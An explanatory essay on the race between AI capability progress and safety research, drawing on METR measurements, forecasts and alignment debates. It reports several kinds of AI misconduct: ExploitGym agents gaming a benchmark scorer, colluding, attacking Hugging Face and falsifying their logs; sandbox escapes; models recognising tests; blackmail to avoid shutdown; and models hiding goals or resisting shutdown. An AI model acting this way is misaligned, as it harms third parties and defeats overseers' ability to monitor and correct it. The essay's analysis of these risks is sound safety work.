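# How the pace of AI progress relative to safety research affects catastrophic risk from superintelligence

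## What does it mean to say that safety is in a race with AI progress?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has announced such a system. Definitions differ slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", while *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that also surpasses humans in economic and military ability. Many researchers who expect superintelligence think it could cause a catastrophe, meaning that humans irreversibly lose control or suffer harm on the scale of extinction. Many of them think the size of the danger depends on how far safety research has come by the time superintelligence arrives, and they often describe this as a race between safety and AI progress.

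One side of the race is capability research, which is work that makes AI systems able to do more. Bensinger and colleagues recount, for example, that developers of programs for the board game Go went within a year from programs that had never beaten even the weakest human professionals to programs that never lost to the strongest.

The other side in the race is safety research, work that makes AI systems of a given ability less dangerous. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes an exercise in which one team deliberately planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some of them with tools from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The exercise gave the researchers practice at finding a model's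 faults without making the model more capable.

Much safety research concerns alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Some early writers proposed a stricter standard. In 2014, for example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" (quoted in Nielsen, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, 2024), a phrase that doesn't specify whose values.

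Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to exceeding top experts at nearly everything. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) contrasts a "hard" takeoff, in which machines redesign themselves in rapid cycles, with a slower, more incremental "soft" takeoff.

### The claim

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) describes the race by comparing each developer's capability frontier with its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful systems the developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range is the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The developer needs to keep its frontier inside its safety range. Safety progress widens that range, risk evaluation lets the developer find its limit, and capability restraint is the ability to stop before crossing it.

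Carlsmith's model is mostly about what developers know how to do, but the claim that safety is in a race usually also covers institutions, such as laws, inspectors, emergency plans, and agreements between governments. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress accelerates sharply. In a 2026 essay on policy, Amodei worried that early government action was "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

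To say that safety is in a race with AI progress means that the risk at each level of AI capability depends on how much protective knowledge and institutional readiness exist when that level arrives. On this view, the calendar date matters only through its effect on readiness. If capabilities and preparations were both delayed by ten years, AI would pose the same danger ten years later.

The idea that safety is in a race with AI progress assumes that AI development is not safe by default. Carlsmith notes that someone who thinks it is might draw no danger line at all, and so would see no race to lose. The idea also assumes that effort can change the odds. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers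 train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. Even Bensinger and colleagues, who expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence soon, limit this forecast to superintelligence built with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", so their forecast also depends on the gap between capability and understanding.

The word "race" is misleading in one respect, because it suggests a single finish line. Amodei wrote in 2025 that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves the chance of finding a model's problems. Carlsmith also concedes that safe deployment isn't binary. The edge of the safety range depends on what probability of failure is acceptable, and people will disagree about that.

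### Arrival date, length of takeoff and relative speed

"AI is coming too fast" can mean that superintelligence will arrive early, that the takeoff will be short, or that capability research is progressing faster than safety research. People arguing about timing often switch between these meanings. A hypothetical timeline helps to distinguish them.

Suppose that superintelligence is ten steps beyond the AI of January 2027, and that AI automates software engineering at the fifth step. Each step brings one new safety problem, which researchers must solve before anyone can safely run a system that powerful. (Real research doesn't divide into countable problems, but assuming it does makes the arithmetic easier.) The speed of safety research relative to capabilities research is then the number of problems safety researchers solve for each step capabilities researchers take.

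| Timeline | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence arrives | Length of takeoff | Safety problems solved per rung | Problems solved on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | January 2030 | January 2032 | 24 months | 0.8 | 8 of 10 |
| Later date | January 2038 | January 2040 | 24 months | 0.8 | 8 of 10 |
| Shorter takeoff | July 2031 | January 2032 | 6 months | 0.8 | 8 of 10 |
| Faster safety research | January 2030 | January 2032 | 24 months | 1.0 | 10 of 10 |

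Superintelligence arriving eight years later doesn't help here, because both kinds of work have slowed down together. A shorter takeoff also leaves the final score unchanged, but only because that is assumed in the table. Half of the rungs fall within the takeoff, so safety researchers have to solve the last four problems in six months instead of twenty-four. They would have to work four times as fast just to keep the ratio at 0.8. This is a large part of why a short takeoff worries people. Governments would also have a quarter of the time to react.

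In practice, these quantities rarely change one at a time. In the baseline, safety researchers solve two problems a year during the takeoff. If developers stop just short of superintelligence and wait until January 2033, while safety research continues at the same pace, all ten problems are solved in time. The wait delays the arrival date by a year, stretches the takeoff to 36 months, and raises the relative speed from 0.8 to 1, but only the rise in relative speed helps. The wait would not have helped if safety researchers had also stopped for the year, or if they had needed newer models to study in order to make progress.

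Better computer hardware affects all of these at once. According to *Superintelligence 27* (2015), an online reading group's summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, probably makes the takeoff faster, and lets developers reach it by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built.

### Hazard rate, state risk and step risk

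The hazard rate is the chance that catastrophe happens in a particular month (or year), given that it has not happened before then. Small hazards add up, so at 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe is about 11% over one year and about 21% over two.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates this with a heart patient. Without surgery, the patient has a small risk of dying each day, and the total risk grows the longer they wait. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Waiting may make sense if a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

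The patient faces two kinds of danger that Bostrom had already named in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. State risk grows with the time spent in a given situation. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as its example. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk, sometimes called transition risk, comes from making a transition, however long it takes. The same entry calls AI "perhaps the clearest example" of step risk.

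If superintelligence is a step risk, delaying it helps only if people use the time to make the step safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) describes the resulting tradeoff. A later arrival gives researchers longer to work on alignment, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to nuclear war and asteroids without the help of an aligned superintelligence. Humanity may also have to face other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology, without that help.

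Whether slowing AI progress would reduce the danger depends on how much of the danger is transition risk and how much is state risk. Transition risk comes from the move to more advanced technology, while state risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in a dangerous state. A world that spends years running powerful systems nobody fully trusts is in such a state, and a slower takeoff would keep it there longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, treats the two risks separately. The distinction matters because if the hazard rate depended only on how advanced technology was, slowing down would merely prolong the exposure. The case for slowing down is strongest where the danger comes from the transition and preparation can reduce it. Formal models try to quantify this tradeoff.

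### Where the idea came from

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the broader idea of differential technological development, which is that we should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Bostrom doubted that anyone could fully enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence how fast technologies developed and perhaps in what order. For instance, defences against nanotechnology attacks should be in place before many countries could carry them out.

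The same paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote, in a passage Nielsen calls remarkable. Bostrom reasoned in 2002 that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting it early would help with other threats, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective. He takes the change as a warning about the whole concept, because informed people often disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, looks defensive but may make a country that feels safe behind it more willing to strike first.

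*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a race between Friendly AI (FAI), roughly what people now call aligned superintelligence, and unfriendly AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that Friendly AI requires a long chain of insights, each building on the one before, so adding people does little to speed it up. Developers can build unfriendly AI from many pieces that separate teams work on in parallel, and brute computing power helps them more. Faster economic growth supplies more people and computers to both efforts but helps unfriendly AI more, so slower growth should improve the odds of getting Friendly AI. Yudkowsky would have preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035, though he did not recommend in the post that anyone try to slow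 the economy.

One commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that economic growth is a poor stand-in for the pace of research, because a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy while speeding up work on technologies with military uses. Twelve days later, Katja Grace's *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013) restated Yudkowsky's reasoning and argued that the effect runs in the opposite direction. The premise about parallel work is also at least partly out of date. Yudkowsky pictured safety research as deep mathematical theory, but much of it now consists of experiments on existing models, like the exercise with the planted flaw, and many teams can run these at the same time. Amodei wrote in 2025 that recent interpretability results had "opened up many directions in parallel". Yudkowsky's worry would apply again if aligning superintelligence turns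 out to need a deep theory, but it no longer follows from the work safety researchers do now.

The post's lasting idea was that the relative speed of safety research and AI progress determines the outcome, and that people can change it by speeding up the first or slowing the second. In 2025, Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", said AI progress was too powerful to stop, and mainly called for more interpretability research. By September 2026 that no longer seemed enough, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

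### The other AI race

In newspapers, "the AI race" usually means companies or countries competing to build the most powerful systems first, rather than safety research trying to keep up with AI progress. The two meanings became mixed in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In posts reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", which is a charge about rival firms. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed about the danger but thought the company was trying its best, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger's point is about the state of the research, and it would stand even if Anthropic had no competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with competition between states,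 and propose a system of deterrence modelled on the nuclear standoff to discourage any state from making a bid for dominance.

Safety research can fall behind AI progress even without competition between developers, since a single developer could build a system it did not know how to control. If the safety problems were easy enough, even ten competing developers could move fast without causing harm. Competition still matters because it uses up time that developers might otherwise spend on safety. Carlsmith observes that a cautious developer can stay within its safety range while another does not, and that both have a reason to take bigger risks because each fears that the other will gain power or market share.

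## How fast are capabilities and safety research moving?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the software tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a large set of tasks and has models attempt the same ones. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, regardless of how quickly the model itself works.

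According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take people an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, METR reported "at least" 16 hours. The length of task the best models can complete now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before.

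METR wrote "at least" because it was running out of hard tasks, and 16 hours was near the limit of what it could measure. Some of the human times for long tasks are also estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long ones. In June, METR (2026) tested the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do, though it judged the advance to be roughly on trend.

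Doublings in task length also differ in how much difficulty they add. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder than one that takes 2 minutes, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. In Anthropic's figures, the first year's move from four minutes to an hour and a half is about four and a half doublings, but nearly three of them fall below 30 minutes, where difficulty barely increases. The next year's move, from an hour and a half to twelve hours, is only three doublings, but all of them are above 30 minutes. Progress in the second year was therefore slower when measured in doublings, but probably faster when measured in difficulty.

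METR published a new version of its time-horizon measurement in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work calls for judgment. Developers train models by rewarding successful answers. This is easy in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer, but a computer can't check the choice of a new research direction in the same way.

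### Is AI progress speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale, so it depends less on any one kind of task. Anthropic keeps an internal version, which METR used in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far of a company's pace. METR's team spent more than eleven weeks at the company, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

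METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

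METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That guess matters more than the doubling because it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. It is also the hardest part for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

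In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of AI capabilities. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before.

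Better algorithms need researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, tripling the output from a fixed stock of computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour, then raises this to about ten times because researchers moving this quickly use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

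The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If that figure is 1.3 instead of 2, labour needs to be only about two and a half times as productive. Cotra acknowledges the uncertainty, but she reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The company had told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

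### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff at the company, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI.

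Polls like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own past research had also found that people judge such things badly. Timed experiments are stronger evidence. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

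People still choose the goals in that test. To look for signs of judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had gone wrong, the figures show that models improved, but not that Claude has better judgment than its users. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release. It called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

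### What the figures imply for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Five days after METR's study came out, the group brought its forecasts sharply forward in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The group combined METR's doubling with its 80% guess and inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive of the group's models.

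All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would complete the takeoff. They used several methods to arrive at the 2027 date.

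| What the forecasters extended | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Models' skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

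The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data, METR's interpretation of it, or both. If METR's 80% figure is badly wrong, several estimates in the table would change together. Lifland and colleagues name the METR study as their biggest single source. They also warn that they wrote their post quickly and it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

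Critics argue that index scores overstate how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the time horizons predicted from models' index scores with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs inside the two companies. For tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's actual horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

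These results and METR's can both be true, since models may be improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks while still struggling with messy ones. The disagreement is about how much that struggle holds back AI research. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If that is right, Naam's ratios could stay large for some time without capability research slowing much.

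### Measuring safety research

Headcount is the easiest thing to measure. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated the staff of each organisation in the field and arrived at a total of about 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them in technical research. The total depends heavily on who counts as a safety worker, because some work also improves capabilities. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product.

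Staff counts and salaries are also becoming a worse guide to safety research output, because AI now does some of the research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

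The clear scoring rule probably helped a great deal. In one of METR's November tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which is a form of safety work, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If AI most speeds up research that is easy to check, it may help capability research more than the parts of safety research that depend on judgment.

How a lab divides its computing power would be better evidence of its priorities than its headcount, since safety and capability experiments compete for the same chips. Companies rarely commit to a number, but in July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received that share. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial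 fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, which could mean 10% or 40%.

Test results are a better guide to whether models are getting safer than the amount of people, money and chips involved, and some results have improved quickly. Anthropic places its models in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with deliberate gaps and checks whether they use files or passwords from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, which came five months later, in 3.1%.

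Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test.

In the worst case, a model would break out in 39% of scenarios when it didn't suspect a test and never when it did. If it went from suspecting a test in none of the scenarios to suspecting one in 92% of them, its score would fall from 39% to 3.1%, but it would be just as dangerous in real use. Nobody has shown that this happened with Mythos 5.2, and better training may well explain most of the improvement. But the test score alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and it becomes less informative as models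 get better at recognising tests.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The behavior of AI agents that slip out of their developers' control is another kind of evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to break into test programs through particular security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. OpenAI had accidentally given most of these agents impossible tasks.

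About 1,200 agents ended up on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Their main aim was to fool the program that scored the benchmark. To learn how it worked, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and they ran their own code on its servers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group. Some also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and managed it on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked.

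The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI while its own inquiry was still under way, and they did not examine some earlier incidents. But they had access to over a thousand unedited transcripts, and the main facts are not in dispute.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down, the incident and the acceleration of AI research. The incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about the same misbehaviour from more capable systems. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also doesn't see the incident as one company's mistake, since milder ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 supports this view. According to The Decoder, METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and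 OpenAI to document 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

The argument that safety is behind therefore rests on a forecast that capabilities will grow faster than developers can remove this kind of behaviour. The incident shows that in July 2026 a leading developer could not keep its agents within their limits, even during its own test. It provides little evidence of how quickly developers are fixing the problem, because there is no earlier incident of the same kind to compare it with. The count of 44 has the same weakness, since it also rises when companies run more agents or look harder for incidents. Cotra, one of the investigators, considers METR's later finding about the speed of research much bigger news about AI risk than the attack.

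### Why nobody can measure the gap

The head of Anthropic thinks safety is falling behind capabilities, although a direct comparison of two of the company's own measurements would put safety well ahead. Its capability scores have been rising about twice as fast as before, while the rate of escapes in its sandbox test fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level in five months.

The data don't contradict Amodei, because the two figures have no common unit. Comparing them would require knowing how much danger each capability gain adds and how much each safety result removes, and no one knows either. A model whose time horizon grows from 16 to 32 hours may be hardly more dangerous, or it may now be able to run a cyberattack from start to finish. A twelvefold drop in one kind of misbehaviour reduces the danger a lot if that kind leads to disaster, but very little if a more capable model would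 find another way to cause one. Doubling the number of safety researchers might double the rate of useful results, or barely change it if they all wait for the same scarce chips.

The hypothetical timelines in the previous section avoided the difficulty by counting safety problems solved per step of capability. Formal models do so by assuming a value for safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research reduces later danger. Benchmarks don't directly measure either number.

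The claim that safety research is falling behind is a judgment, but good evidence supports it. Developers' AI agents have broken out of their limits, evaluators are running short of tasks hard enough for the best models, and the most encouraging safety scores come from models that often identify the situation as a possible test. Someone who gives more weight to the sandbox results, or to models' poor performance on ordinary work, could reasonably be less worried.

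Website claims that safety research is a particular number of years behind capability research deserve skepticism, because the two share no scale for measuring a lag. One can measure the lag between two companies' models in years by looking up when the first reached a given score and when the second matched it. A claim that safety is three years behind is a guess unless the writer specifies which safeguards today's models need and estimates when researchers will have them.

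## Why would more time lower the risk, and how much time is needed?

Nobody can say how many years safety research is behind, but many researchers think that more time would lower the risk. Their argument has four premises:

1. If people build an unsafe superintelligence, they may not be able to undo the damage and try again.
2. Safety methods therefore have to work on a superintelligence before anyone has fully tested them on one.
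3. Researchers need time to find such methods and check them.
4. If AI progress slows down, people will use the extra time for this work.

Someone who rejects any one of these has less reason to want a delay.

### Could people recover from a failure?

Bensinger and colleagues think developers probably could not change the goal of a superintelligent AI or switch it off. Either step would make the AI less likely to achieve its goal, so a capable AI will tend to prevent both. They compare this to the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. Developers can overrule a weak AI that behaves this way, but they might never regain control of one much smarter than themselves. The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published their essay, put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

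Other AI systems might limit the damage. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI systems pointed in the right direction are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that is carelessly built or misused. But the defending systems would have to be about as capable as the dangerous one and free of its flaws. Copies of a single model share the same flaws, and in the OpenAI incident about 700 agents joined the same attack.

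The premise is hard to reject because it requires only that a failure may be permanent. Even if people could recover from nine failures out of ten, trial and error would be a terrible way to develop superintelligence.

### Can researchers test safety methods in advance?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky accepts that human scientists might solve every alignment problem he lists if they had 100 years and could keep retrying. He worries that they will have to succeed on the "first critical try" instead. He points out that for decades most neural networks relied on the sigmoid, a fairly complicated function that works badly in networks with many layers. Researchers eventually switched to a much simpler function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and it worked far better. Yudkowsky expects the first attempt to align a superintelligence to rely on the equivalent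 of sigmoids, because nobody will have had time to find the simple methods that work.

Developers already fix many faults as they appear, but they couldn't fix wrong goals that a model hid from them. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that a smart enough model with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would consider them wrong, and hide them until it no longer needed to.

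Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) explains why success with today's models may not carry over. People can now read a record of what a model did, decide whether it misbehaved, change the training and check again. They will lose this ability once models do work that people can't follow. The misaligned models that researchers have caught so far were also easy to catch, and often wrote down their bad intentions in their reasoning. Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks, such as running a business for profit, because such tasks reward a model for acquiring resources and influence. In early 2024 he gave this kind of training a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophe, and in late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun to train models this way.

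Even the OpenAI incident is an easy case in Hubinger's sense, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning.

The most developed reply is from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence and now works at Anthropic. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the model's work because alignment research is their own field. The model can then help align a slightly better one. If each step is small enough, nobody ever has to rely on a method that hasn't been tested on a similar system.

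Leike supports this with results from 2025. Anthropic used one model to try to provoke another into misbehaving, and a third to judge the outcome. By this measure, its models improved greatly between May and November. A modest amount of targeted training also almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike considered whether the models had simply learned to recognise tests. Anthropic had removed some of one model's training data that made it more aware of tests, and the finished model was both less aware of them and better behaved.

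Others are optimistic for similar reasons. A commenter under *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* suggests that if takeoff is slow, researchers can test their methods on weaker models and expect the methods to work reasonably well later. A reply under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points to probes, simple tools for reading a model's internal activity. Probes were very good at detecting deception in a model that researchers had trained to deceive, and they kept working when researchers trained the model to evade them.

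All of this evidence comes from models whose behaviour people can still check, which Leike calls doing alignment "on easy mode". He accepts that aligning superintelligence is an unsolved problem. His plan also needs time, because a step is only small if developers check each new model before building the next. If AI research speeds up until several steps happen in a month, developers will have to skip some of the checks. So someone can accept Leike's reply to Yudkowsky and still want AI progress to slow down.

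### What time does for research

Extra time lets researchers run more experiments and correct more mistakes. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that people can't plan safety methods far in advance and have to develop them by repeatedly testing them on real models. Kokotajlo expects developers to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps redo a training run with a different design. Each stop might take only months, but together they could take years. He also expects a safety tax, meaning that a safely trained model may need a longer training run.

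Yudkowsky's 2013 argument relied on the idea that extra people speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a hypothetical alignment project that takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into tasks that each take one person five years and can be done at the same time by different people. The other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years, however many people help.

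Twenty people would finish this project in 50 years, and forty would finish it in 25. Four hundred people would also need 25 years, because each of the four long pieces takes 25 years no matter how many people are available. Suppose superintelligence is 26 years away, and a discovery completes all 900 years of shareable work at once but brings superintelligence forward by two years. The long pieces would still take 25 years, so the project would finish a year after superintelligence arrives instead of a year before.

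Soares, who works at MIRI, thinks real alignment research includes both parallel and sequential work. Many people can observe how current models behave in parallel, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more sequential. Soares compares it to Einstein's general relativity, which took one person years of thought. Scientific fields also tend to build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas, sees how to replace them. If alignment has to go through three such replacements, five years won't be enough, however many people join the field.

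A commenter under the post objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up a lot when more people join in, as in wartime. Another commenter replied that researchers don't yet understand alignment well enough to treat it as engineering. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) favors the engineering approach, on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and "dumb hacks" instead of theory. Leike's results fit that view so far, but they are weaker evidence about superintelligence, where Soares expects the long pieces to be.

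The philosopher Toby Ord calls this sequential quality "serial depth". His *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. But Ord is least sure about this consideration. The examples he knew from business suggested that people need to start a couple of years ahead at most, far less than Soares's 25.

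Ord also explains why a year close to the danger can be worth more than a much earlier one. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so early research may address the wrong problem, or a problem that later tools would have made easy. Ord thought technical work in 2014 might plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. Recruitment and training are more valuable early because their benefits accumulate. An hour spent recruiting early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.

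When Ord wrote, the typical expert in one survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The difficulty of predicting so far ahead which research would be useful was then a strong reason to put off technical work. It is a much weaker reason now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. People given an extra year today would know far better how to use it than they would have then.

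### Would people use the time for safety?

One earlier attempt to set time aside went badly. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes an OpenAI team, co-led by Leike, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligence in four years, by July 2027. The team, whose plan was much the same as the one Leike proposes now, lasted only ten months.

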